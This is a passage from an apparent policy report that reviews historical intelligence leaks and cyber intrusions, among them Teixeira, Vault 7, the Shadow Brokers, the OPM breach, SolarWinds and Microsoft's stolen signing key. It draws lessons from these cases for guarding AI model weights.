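The leak by Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, is a fairer test of the 2011 order than Snowden's, because agencies had had more than ten years to comply. Teixeira worked on computers for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod and had access to JWICS, one of the two networks Snowden had copied from, so that he could maintain it. He used that access to read intelligence reports and shared them in a chat group on Discord, a social media platform.

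The FBI thinks he began posting in February 2022, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). At first he typed out the documents' contents in his own words. Around January 2023 he began taking documents home and posting photographs of them, because he worried about being caught copying text at work.

In the summer of 2022 a colleague saw him reading intelligence reports and told his supervisor, who wrote nothing down. In September a colleague saw him writing on a sticky note while he looked at classified material. The unit told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he had destroyed it. In October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that his superiors doubted he should have known the facts behind them, and they ordered him to stop his "deep dives". In January 2023 a colleague caught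 him reading intelligence again. Security officials then heard a heavily softened account and did not see the memos his supervisors had written.

Investigators concluded that three people who understood their duty to report had deliberately failed to do so. Some members of the unit had feared that security officials might "overreact". The Air Force had an office that collected signs of insider threats from across the service, as the 2011 order envisaged, but it never received the reports it needed to act. Manning's sergeant had similarly kept his memos to himself.

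The unit had also weakened the need-to-know rule by encouraging computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. Many people there thought a Top Secret clearance and an account entitled them to read anything they could find on JWICS. Investigators had found some negative information during Teixeira's background check but did not pass it to his unit. At night he worked in a crew of three that sometimes had the building to itself. Its members could be alone for hours, and nobody monitored what they printed.

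The Pentagon learned of Teixeira's leak in April 2023, when his photographs spread from Discord to larger platforms, about 14 months after he began leaking. The FBI arrested him on April 13. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, removed the wing's commander and took the intelligence group off its mission (MPR News, *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak*, 2023). Teixeira pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

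The NSA's fixes would have only partly helped. Printer monitoring could have caught the documents he took home, and a second person in the room might have deterred him. Limits on removable media would have made no difference, because he used paper and his memory. A model's weights are too large to write out by hand, but a description of a new training method could fit on a sticky note.

### Cases since then

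Better records have helped investigators find leakers after the fact. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, printed a secret report on Russian hacking and mailed it to The Intercept. After the news site showed the government a copy, the NSA found from its records that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. The FBI arrested her within days, before the article appeared. But the agency's monitoring had not stopped her from walking out with the report, and the investigation began only because a journalist asked about it.

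Jareh Dalke worked at the NSA for less than a month in 2022 and left with classified files. Counterintelligence caught him only later, when he offered the files to an FBI employee he believed was a Russian agent. In April 2024 a judge sentenced him to nearly 22 years in prison.

In October 2024 Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, took them home, photographed them and sent them to other people. The documents were on social media the next day. The FBI arrested him less than four weeks later, and a court sentenced him to 37 months in 2025. Prosecutors said he had been printing secrets and taking them home since that spring, so he was using Teixeira's method within about a year of the Air Force's report on it.

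In May 2025, the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. The FBI had begun investigating after a tip. Prosecutors accused him of trying to give secrets to a friendly foreign government. They said he had copied classified information onto a notepad at his desk over about three days and carried the pages out.

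## Theft of NSA and CIA hacking tools

The NSA and the CIA write software for breaking into foreign computers and phones. Much of it relies on vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in ordinary programs such as Windows that let an outsider take control. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is an exploit for a vulnerability that the program's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed.

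Manning and Snowden mostly took documents, which help only people who can act on the information, whereas an exploit works for anyone who knows how to run it. A copy works as well as the original, and the thief doesn't need the people who wrote it or the years they spent on it. John Walker's keys were similar, but each one soon expired. Hacking tools are therefore the closest precedent for model weights among the things governments have lost. A stolen exploit keeps its full value until the program's maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix, but stolen weights have no such limit.

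### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some hacking tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. It claimed to have taken them from the Equation Group, security researchers' name for a very capable hacking team they believe belongs to the NSA. Bruce Schneier's blog post *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* pointed out that some of the tools had names that also appear in Snowden's documents, which made the claim easy to believe.

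The auction raised hardly any money, and the group gave tools away over the following months. It released its main collection on April 14, 2017, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team of the EU's institutions. The collection included EternalBlue, an exploit that could take over Windows computers across a network.

Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organizations had not installed the update. On May 12, four weeks after the release, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files for ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments. On June 27 different attackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which destroyed data in Ukraine and then at international companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drugmaker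 Merck. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

Both attacks caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). Estimates for WannaCry reach about $4 billion, and the White House put NotPetya at more than $10 billion. EternalBlue accounts for only part of this, because NotPetya reached its first victims through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and also spread by using passwords it collected. But North Korea got one of the NSA's best exploits free from the internet and, as far as anyone knows, had no source inside the agency.

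### A Chinese group had a tool first

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group it calls Buckeye had used Equation Group tools on March 31, 2016, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. The first known target was in Hong Kong, and an hour later Buckeye attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

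Buckeye's main borrowed tool was a version of DoublePulsar, a program that gives an attacker continued access to a computer. The Shadow Brokers published DoublePulsar in April 2017, but Buckeye's version was different and seemed newer, since it could handle later editions of Windows, so it probably came from somewhere else. Symantec's *Buckeye* does not identify the source, but suggests that the group may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. The report finds less support for the possibilities that Buckeye got into a badly secured Equation Group server or that an insider gave it the tool.

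Buckeye never used the software that the NSA's operators apparently ran their tools from, which suggests that the group had only a few of the agency's tools. This fits the rebuilding theory. If the theory is right, the NSA revealed the tool by using it, without anyone breaking its secrecy rules, and better vetting or guards could not have prevented that.

### Harold Martin and Nghia Pho

The US government has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got their tools, and prosecutors have not charged anyone with supplying them. The newest files in the first release dated from 2013, and Schneier concluded that someone had hacked the NSA that year. If so, the theft may have gone unnoticed for up to three years. One theory is that NSA operators left tools on an outside server they used for attacks, and other hackers took over the server. But the April 2017 collection contained internal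 slides about spying on banks, which operators would have had little reason to put on such a server. The slides suggest that at least some of the material came from inside the agency, or from the home of someone who worked there.

At least two such people had classified files at home. Harold Martin, the Booz Allen contractor whom the FBI arrested two weeks after the first release, had worked for a series of contractors since the 1990s. Agents found papers and digital storage in his house, his car and an unlocked shed, and prosecutors estimated the digital material at 50 terabytes or more. He came to the government's attention partly through Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Politico reported in 2019 that shortly before the Shadow Brokers' first post, Kaspersky researchers had received odd Twitter messages from an account they linked to Martin, and that they had told the NSA.

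The timing made Martin an obvious suspect, but prosecutors never accused him of giving anything to anyone. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defense information and received nine years in prison. His lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder.

Nghia Pho, an NSA employee, developed software in the agency's hacking unit. Between 2010 and 2015 he took classified material home. He later said he wanted to work in the evenings to earn better performance reviews. His home computer ran Kaspersky's antivirus program. In 2017 American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used the program to find and take NSA files from a home computer like his, and that Israeli intelligence had warned the Americans after breaking into Kaspersky's network.

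Kaspersky denied helping Russian intelligence. It said its program had collected the files in 2014 because it recognized them as hacking tools, and that its chief executive had ordered staff to delete them. It also said the computer had other malware on it, so someone else could have taken the files. Outsiders can't determine who got them, but either way, working NSA tools were on a computer the agency didn't control. In 2018 a court sentenced Pho to five and a half years in prison. The NSA's former director, Michael Rogers, told the court that the agency had abandoned important initiatives because of what Pho did.

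Both men had clearances and worked in buildings with guards and controlled entrances, yet they took files home for years.

### Vault 7

The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence built its hacking tools on a separate development network. On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing files from that network under the name Vault 7, and by that autumn it had released detailed descriptions of 35 tools. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks. The agency's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (October 2017) called the theft the largest data loss in CIA history.

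The investigators described security at the center as "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, so a login did not reliably show who was using the account. The network had no effective controls on removable media, and users could open old files indefinitely. The center had not compartmented most of its sensitive cyber weapons, although the CIA routinely compartments its human sources.

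The network also lacked thorough server logs and software to monitor users, so the task force could only estimate that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

The investigators also found that the network had complied with every CIA requirement at the time. The agency had stricter safeguards on its main office network but let the teams running specialized systems police themselves. The investigators wrote that if the thief had given the files to a foreign state and nobody had published them, the CIA might still not know about the theft, and that the same was true of most data on its specialized systems. This is the strongest evidence from the theft that files are not necessarily safe just because an intelligence agency holds them.

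The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the finished versions of the tools. That folder was better protected, and its size of several terabytes made it harder to steal. WikiLeaks also kept publishing from older versions when newer ones would have been easier to use.

### Joshua Schulte

The thief was Joshua Schulte, a programmer at the center who had also been one of its server administrators. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* gives the prosecution's account. In March 2016, managers moved him to another branch after he feuded with a colleague. In April he used his administrator powers to restore the access he had lost to a project. His managers noticed, warned him and took those powers away from all the developers.

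But Schulte had already opened an administrator session that the managers did not know about. On the evening of April 20, after his colleagues had left, he used it to copy the center's backups, restore the network to its earlier state and delete hundreds of log files. He sent the material to WikiLeaks from home. The CIA had identified the right man and the right kind of misconduct just before the theft, but it failed to check for open sessions when it revoked his privileges.

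WikiLeaks published mostly manuals, along with a limited amount of source code, and no attack on the scale of WannaCry followed. But prosecutors said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and damaged its ability to gather intelligence abroad, since a target who knows how a tool behaves can look for it. According to Fortune (2024), the trial judge said that "we will likely never know the full extent of the damage".

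The jury at Schulte's first trial in 2020 convicted him only of lying to the FBI and contempt of court. A second jury found him guilty of the theft in July 2022, and a third convicted him in 2023 of offenses involving child sexual abuse images, which agents had found on his computer. In February 2024 the judge sentenced him to 40 years. Most of the sentence was for the leak, and it was the longest to date for disclosing defense information outside traditional spying, according to *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case* from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

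The task force's findings became public only because the report was used as evidence at his first trial. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted excerpt and asked the director of national intelligence what he was doing about the problems, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Private companies sell the same kind of software to governments. Trenchant, which belongs to the American defense contractor L3Harris, sells exploits to the United States and its closest allies. Its former general manager, Peter Williams, had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA. In April 2022, he contacted Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys exploits and resells them to customers including the Russian government, using the name "John Taylor". Over three years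 he sold Operation Zero eight of Trenchant's tools, under contracts worth up to about $4 million.

Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network. Williams copied the tools to a portable hard drive, moved them to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or the company. None of this triggered a security alert, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, by the cybersecurity journalist Kim Zetter.

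In October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. Trenchant put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry, which concluded that nobody had broken into the network. The company fired one of his subordinates, who has denied taking anything. In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell another tool for up to $500,000, and soon afterward met FBI agents about the thefts. He confessed in August, when they confronted him with the evidence.

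Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the company's loss at $35 million. Zero Day reported that this figure was Williams's own guess about two of the tools, and that the court later ordered him to pay the companies $10 million. His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products and not classified.

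Trenchant was no better than the CIA at catching an insider. It also made the mistake of letting the thief oversee the inquiry, which outside investigators would probably have avoided. But the FBI found the leak, even though the government did not own the company.

Williams might have received a longer sentence if the material he took had been classified, since each trade secret count carried at most ten years. But the effect of classification on sentencing is less clear than Schulte's 40 years suggests, because Pho, who took classified tools from the NSA itself, received a shorter sentence than Williams.

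### How quickly the software spread

The Shadow Brokers made EternalBlue available to everyone at once by publishing it, and a worldwide attack followed in 28 days. Stolen tools spread less visibly when thieves sell them. The US Treasury said that Operation Zero had resold the stolen Trenchant tools to at least one unauthorized user, according to MeriTalk. Williams kept selling even after he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. The US attorney in Washington said that foreign hackers had probably used the exploits against many victims but did not name any.

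Another set of exploits went from targeted surveillance to criminal use in less than a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that a surveillance company's customer was using against a few chosen targets in February 2025. By summer a suspected Russian espionage group had put it on Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it on a large number of fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not know how the kit passed from one group to the next, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

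The kit worked only on iPhone software from December 2023 or earlier, so it was already out of date when Google first saw it. It remained useful because many people do not update their phones. Symantec also found a version of Buckeye's tool that someone had apparently built after Microsoft fixed both of the vulnerabilities it used. Its apparent build date was March 23, 2019, two years after the first fix and eleven days after the second.

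## The theft of US personnel and clearance records from the Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources department. Between July 2014 and March 2015, hackers copied three sets of its records: background investigations covering about 21.5 million people, personnel files on 4.2 million current and former federal employees, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. Many people appear in more than one set, so the number of victims is smaller than the sum of these figures. The hackers took no warhead designs or hacking tools, but they did take the files the government had compiled to decide whom it could trust with such secrets.

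### What a clearance file contains

Anyone who applies for a security clearance fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages that asks about relatives, foreign friends, debts, arrests and past jobs. According to Krebs on Security (2016), the stolen files often recorded whether an applicant had used illegal drugs, consulted someone about a mental health condition or got into financial trouble through gambling. Applicants have good reason to be frank, because lying on the form is a crime and investigators also question people who know them. About 1.8 million of the 21.5 million people whose records were stolen were not applicants themselves, and most of these were applicants' spouses or partners.

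In July 2014, after the press reported an earlier intrusion at OPM, Schneier on Security's *Hackers Steal Personal Information of US Security-Clearance Holders* (2014) said clearance holders' personal information would be "a nice database to have" for a government looking for people to blackmail or bribe. That same month, an undetected intruder began copying OPM's investigation files.

### Two intruders

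The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the committee's Republican staff, who had difficulty getting some of the evidence. OPM blacked out nearly every name in its visitor logs, wiped a security company's device before returning it, and handed over many documents in full only after a subpoena.

The earliest trace of the hackers dates from July 2012. OPM did not find the problem itself; the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team told it on March 20, 2014, that data was leaving its network. Tucker (2016), in *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack*, attributes the discovery to the department's Einstein warning system, which picked up suspicious traffic between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m., while SecurityWeek reports that a third party tipped off the emergency team.

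This intruder, whom the committee's staff call Hacker X1, had taken manuals and other documents describing how OPM's systems fitted together. OPM chose to watch him for two months, with help from the FBI, the NSA and others, to learn how he worked. This was reasonable, since an intruder expelled too early may come back through an entrance the defenders have not found. In May he installed software that records keystrokes on several database administrators' computers, and he was getting close to the clearance files. On May 27 OPM carried out a plan it called the "Big Bang", resetting administrators' accounts and taking the affected machines offline.

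But a second intruder, Hacker X2, had logged in on May 7 with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that did background investigations for OPM. X2 installed malware and a back door, and still had access after the Big Bang. X2 copied the background investigations in July and August. In December it took the 4.2 million personnel records from an Interior Department data center that stored them for OPM, and on March 26, 2015, it took the fingerprints.

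On April 15, 2015, OPM found the first sign of X2 when a contract employee traced outgoing data to an internet address registered to "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name. OPM then ran a detection tool from the security company Cylance across its network. A Cylance official told the committee that the tool "lit up like a Christmas tree". X2 had been inside the network for about eleven months.

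OPM told the public that the two breaches were unrelated. The committee's staff thought they were connected and possibly coordinated, because the two hackers, X1 and X2, went after the same target at about the same time with similar skill. If so, X1 may have drawn attention away from X2, though nobody has shown that the hackers planned this.

Nobody knows the full loss, for much the same reason as at the CIA's hacking center. OPM began logging traffic in and out of its clearance system only in March 2014, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), so most of what the hackers did before then can't be reconstructed.

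### A password and ten years of warnings

When X2 arrived, 99 percent of OPM's users needed only a password to log in, although federal rules had long required a second proof of identity. The committee's staff concluded that this second check would have kept X2 from continuing to use the stolen credentials. OPM introduced the check for remote logins in early 2015, but X2 already had a back door by then and still took the fingerprints that March.

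OPM's Office of Inspector General (OIG) had warned since at least 2005 that the agency's systems were vulnerable. It published its *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit* (2014) on November 12, 2014, between the thefts of the investigations and the personnel files. The audit found 11 major systems running without a valid authorization, the formal approval that an agency gives after testing a system's security. The inspector general called the number "alarming", as Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership* recounts.

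OPM had also spent very little on cybersecurity. The House Oversight Committee put its spending at $7 million in 2015, the least of the 24 agencies it listed, compared with $303 million at the Department of Energy. This was partly because the clearance files were not classified. A single form reveals one person's private life, and its disclosure would rarely harm the country, so OPM kept the forms on an ordinary network connected to the internet, even though millions of them together were a major intelligence asset.

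This limits what the case can show about state security. The theft is evidence that a government can misjudge which of its files need air gaps and guards, but since the hackers faced neither, it is not evidence that those measures fail.

### Where the Democrats disagreed

The committee's Democrats refused to endorse the staff report. In *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2016), Elijah Cummings, their senior member, complained that the report neglected the role of contractors. He had a point, since X2 used a contractor's login and hackers had also broken into the contractors' own systems. The breach at KeyPoint affected 48,000 federal employees, according to Federal News Network. USIS, another company that investigated applicants for OPM, also suffered a breach, lost its OPM contract and went bankrupt.

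The Democrats also defended Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, saying that tools she had deployed caught X2. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, had demanded her resignation before the inquiry began. The Wall Street Journal had reported that CyTech, a company demonstrating its software at OPM, discovered the breach. But House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Evidence Obtained By Committee Debunks Claim That CyTech Was First* (2016) dates OPM's discovery to five or six days before the April 21 demonstration, which agrees with the discovery date the Republicans gave.

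The people running OPM's network discovered the theft themselves, unlike the Navy with John Walker or the CIA with Joshua Schulte. But they discovered it only after the intruders had taken all three sets of records.

Cummings said that nobody in the intelligence agencies had detected X2 either. This counts against the argument that the state should guard model weights because the NSA understands foreign hackers, since the NSA was helping OPM watch one intruder when another got in. But the public doesn't know how much of OPM's network the NSA could see, and NSA staff may have had only a small role.

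### Who did it

American officials have generally blamed China. The Republican staff attributed the breach discovered in 2014 to a group that security companies call Axiom and the one discovered in 2015 to a group called Deep Panda, Federal News Network reported. The staff based this on malicious software and methods that resembled those in earlier attacks. Security experts regard both groups as Chinese state hackers, according to Dark Reading, but Chaffetz would say only that the attack came from overseas.

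The software used in a hack is weak evidence of who did it, because hackers copy and share tools. The Chinese group Buckeye, for instance, used a version of an NSA program. In June 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. That December China's state news agency reported that the theft was criminal, not state-sponsored. The Washington Post, citing American officials, reported that the Chinese government had arrested some hackers in connection with the theft. The criminal explanation is hard to believe, because nobody has publicly confirmed a sale of the files and a foreign intelligence service would get far more out of them than a credit card thief would.

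### CIA officers in Beijing

CIA officers abroad often pose as diplomats. The CIA checks its own applicants' backgrounds, so its officers' files were not in OPM's database. A Chinese analyst could therefore have looked for CIA officers by checking which American embassy staff were missing from the stolen records. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn several officers from the Beijing embassy for this reason, and Krebs on Security repeated the account.

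The inference is plausible but would be unreliable in practice. A real diplomat could also be missing if OPM had never held that person's records, and an analyst would need a reasonably complete copy of the database to learn anything from an absence. The reported withdrawal shows that the CIA took the risk seriously, but not that China identified anyone. The CIA's losses of agents inside China began around 2010, too early for these files to explain them. The fingerprints are a longer-lasting problem because an officer who later travels under another name cannot change them.

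### Anthem and Equifax

Private companies that hold personal data in bulk have made similar mistakes. Attackers stole records on nearly 79 million people from Anthem, an American health insurer. The intrusion began in February 2014, when someone at a subsidiary opened a phishing email, a message designed to trick its reader into giving an attacker access. Anthem discovered it in January 2015, when a database administrator noticed a query running under his name that he had not started.

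Equifax, a credit bureau, collects people's borrowing histories. In March 2017 a fix became available for a flaw in Apache Struts, widely used web software, but Equifax failed to install it on one of its systems. Hackers got in that May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but an expired security certificate had stopped it from working. When staff renewed the certificate at the end of July, they saw the suspicious traffic almost at once.

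| Victim | How the hackers got in | From entry to discovery | From first known theft to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM (Hacker X2) | A contractor's stolen login, with no second proof of identity | About 11 months | About 9 months |
| Anthem | A phishing email | About 11 months | About 7 weeks |
| Equifax | A known flaw that staff had not fixed | About 2½ months | Less than 2½ months |

The attackers were probably similar in all three cases, since American prosecutors later charged a member of a China-based hacking group over Anthem and four Chinese military officers over Equifax. China denied involvement in the Equifax theft. If the same government holds all three collections, it can combine a person's clearance file with their health insurance and credit records.

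The companies noticed the theft of data sooner than OPM did, though only OPM had spent the previous spring watching another hacker in its network. Three cases are too few to say that companies are better at noticing theft, and a neglected agency and two careless companies are weak evidence of how the NSA would compare with a well-defended AI lab. But a government AI project would depend on agencies like OPM for its personnel records, however well it guarded its own buildings.

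### A list of people to approach

A spy service that wants to recruit an insider has to find out who has access to secrets and which of those people might be open to an offer. That normally takes patient work on one person at a time, but a service that has stolen clearance files can skip much of it. More thorough vetting makes the files more useful to the thief, because a gambling debt or a brother in Shanghai helps the government judge an applicant and would also help a spy service recruit them. Clearing thousands of AI researchers would add their files to these records.

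Nobody has publicly tied a recruitment to the OPM files, and the damage may be smaller than the worst predictions. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and John Walker all offered their services, so Moscow did not need personnel records to find them. The files would be more useful for recruiting people who would never volunteer but might give in to money or to pressure on a relative.

The government mainly responded by offering identity protection and credit monitoring, under a contract arrangement worth up to an estimated $500 million. These services guard against fraud, but they do not help an official whom a foreign intelligence service already knows to be in debt.

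A source in American intelligence told Krebs on Security of a worry that hackers who could read the records undetected for so long might also have changed them, perhaps to give a clearance to someone they had already recruited. No evidence has emerged that they did, but the gaps in OPM's logs make it hard to rule out.

### Since the breach

By June 2016, OPM reported that it required a second proof of identity from all users, had restricted remote access to government-owned computers, and had installed software to block sensitive data from leaving. A few months after the breach, the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* for 2015, by OPM's Office of the Inspector General (OIG), had criticized the agency for suspending its security authorizations and for being unable to list the devices on its own network accurately, which made its new monitoring tools less useful. According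 to the audit summary quoted by Dissent (2015) in *OPM OIG Audit Finds Significant Problems Remain*, up to 23 major systems lacked a valid authorization, about twice as many as before the breach was discovered.

The government then moved background investigations to the Pentagon, where the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has run most of them since 2019. The Pentagon also began building a new computer system, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), which it planned to finish in 2019. In February 2026 Alissa Czyz of GAO told a House subcommittee that NBIS would not be ready until 2027 or 2028 and that its schedule was still unreliable, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. The Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems through fiscal 2024 and expected to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031, DefenseScoop reported.

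In the meantime, DCSA has kept using old systems that it took over from OPM. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2024) found that, nine years after the theft, DCSA had not fully followed the Pentagon's cybersecurity planning steps or fully put privacy controls in place on either the old systems or the new one.

DCSA's acting director, Justin Overbaugh, told the same 2026 hearing that the agency had drifted from its security mission toward intelligence work, and that weak Pentagon oversight had "allowed DCSA to fail". New Top Secret clearances took more than 200 days on average, 80 percent longer than the government's goal.

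DCSA also inspects the private companies that handle classified information, and this job could extend to AI developers if the government classified their work. Collins (2026) reports in *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* that DCSA inspectors recorded 815 violations in more than 4,600 reviews in fiscal 2025. Nearly 60 percent of the violations involved classified information on an unclassified system. GAO found that DCSA did not use advanced analytic tools to help its field staff spot wider patterns in the violations.

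## Intrusions into US government networks through commercial suppliers

The hacker who copied OPM's clearance files logged in with a contractor's password. Foreign intelligence services have also broken into the companies whose software, cloud services and telephone lines nearly every agency uses. If the US government took over an AI developer, the staff would probably still send email through Microsoft or Google, run their network with commercial tools and talk over a phone company's lines. A hacker could reach them through one of these suppliers, which the government wouldn't own.

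News reports often don't make clear which networks hackers reached. Agencies do most of their daily business on unclassified networks connected to the internet, and keep classified information on separate ones such as SIPRNet and JWICS. Headlines about hackers breaking into the nuclear weapons agency usually refer to its unclassified networks.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor and control the machines on a network. Orion needed broad access to the network, which made it a good place for intruders to hide. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, broke into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022).

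The hackers first inserted test code into Orion. In February 2020 they put a back door in a file that SolarWinds then built into its regular updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. The updates carried SolarWinds's genuine digital signature, so they would have passed a customer's authenticity check.

The hidden file did nothing for about two weeks, to avoid detection. It then collected information about the victim's system and contacted the hackers' servers. The hackers chose which victims to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update but that the hackers went on to compromise fewer than 100. A National Security Council official told GAO that nine federal agencies were among the victims. They included the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for defending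 the other civilian agencies' networks.

FireEye, a private security company, discovered the campaign before the government did. It found an intruder in its own systems in November 2020 and traced it to Orion, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. By then the back door had been in some customers' systems for about eight months. The Justice Department had noticed odd traffic in May from a server running a trial copy of Orion and called in outside investigators and SolarWinds, but none of them found the cause. The NSA was also poorly placed to help, because the hackers worked partly from servers inside the United States, where the law limits what the agency may monitor.

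SolarWinds was mainly at fault, since its customers could not see what it had built into the update. But the agencies had also neglected the risk. In 2020 GAO found that none of 23 agencies had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing supply-chain risk (*Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks*, 2021). Those practices might not have caught a properly signed update. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks, later told Senator Ron Wyden that a simpler measure, blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers, would have neutralized the malware. An AI developer can take the same precaution with the machines that hold its weights.

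According to SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*, 19 agencies did not report the SolarWinds breach as a "major incident", a label that requires them to notify Congress. Many may have had good reason, since the hackers compromised only nine agencies, but 16 gave no explanation.

Nobody has publicly shown that the hackers reached a classified network. The Justice Department said they may have accessed about 3 percent of its email accounts, but it had no sign that they affected classified systems. The Energy Department said it had found the malware only on business networks, including those of the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency.

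### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 Chinese hackers stole US officials' email without breaking into the agencies' own computers. Their victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Department of Homeland Security set up the board in 2022 to investigate serious hacks. Its members came from government and industry.

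When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone with the key can forge a token in another person's name without needing a password. The second proof of identity that OPM lacked would not have stopped this method.

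The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Two mistakes by Microsoft let them use it to open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing its consumer keys altogether because the manual process had caused a major outage, and it had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old. Microsoft had also failed to update the software that checked tokens, so its mail service for organizations accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

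The intruders chose their targets selectively, reading mail at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the State Department accounts belonged to people preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June.

The State Department found the theft itself. Its security staff had written a rule, "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual programs reading employees' mailboxes. The rule had raised false alarms before, but when it went off in mid-June the staff investigated anyway, and on June 16 they called Microsoft. They had caught the theft about a month after the first known break-in, while OPM's second intruder went undetected for eleven months. The hackers may have started earlier, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

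The rule depended on a log that Microsoft sold as part of a premium license. The Commerce Department had not bought it and learned of the intrusion only when Microsoft told it on June 23. Microsoft then turned on the extra logging, but it could not supply earlier records because it had never collected them. Few organizations that bought the log studied it closely, so the State Department deserves credit for studying it as well as buying it.

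Microsoft shut the hackers out by the end of June. It drew up 46 theories of how they might have got the key, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer that could break its encryption. In September it published a blog post saying that a crash report had most likely captured the key by accident. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence of a crash report containing the key, but it did not correct the post until the following March, after repeated questions from the board. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key.

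The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that other cloud companies, including Google, Amazon and Oracle, had protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, keeps a database of the login tokens it issues, so it can reject a forged one even if the signature is valid. Google had rebuilt its login systems after a 2009 Chinese hacking campaign that investigators have linked to the group behind the Microsoft intrusion.

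The case shows that a very rich company with its own staff of spy hunters can lose its most valuable secret and have no record of the loss. The comparison with Google suggests that differences among private companies matter a good deal, and that a company can learn from a serious attack.

Microsoft did respond to the criticism. Days after the review came out, Robert Joyce, a board member who had run cybersecurity at the NSA, credited it with significant efforts to replace old systems (Joyce 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). But in January 2024 Microsoft had disclosed that the SVR, the Russian service behind SolarWinds, had broken into its senior staff's email. It later found that the SVR had also accessed some of its source code.

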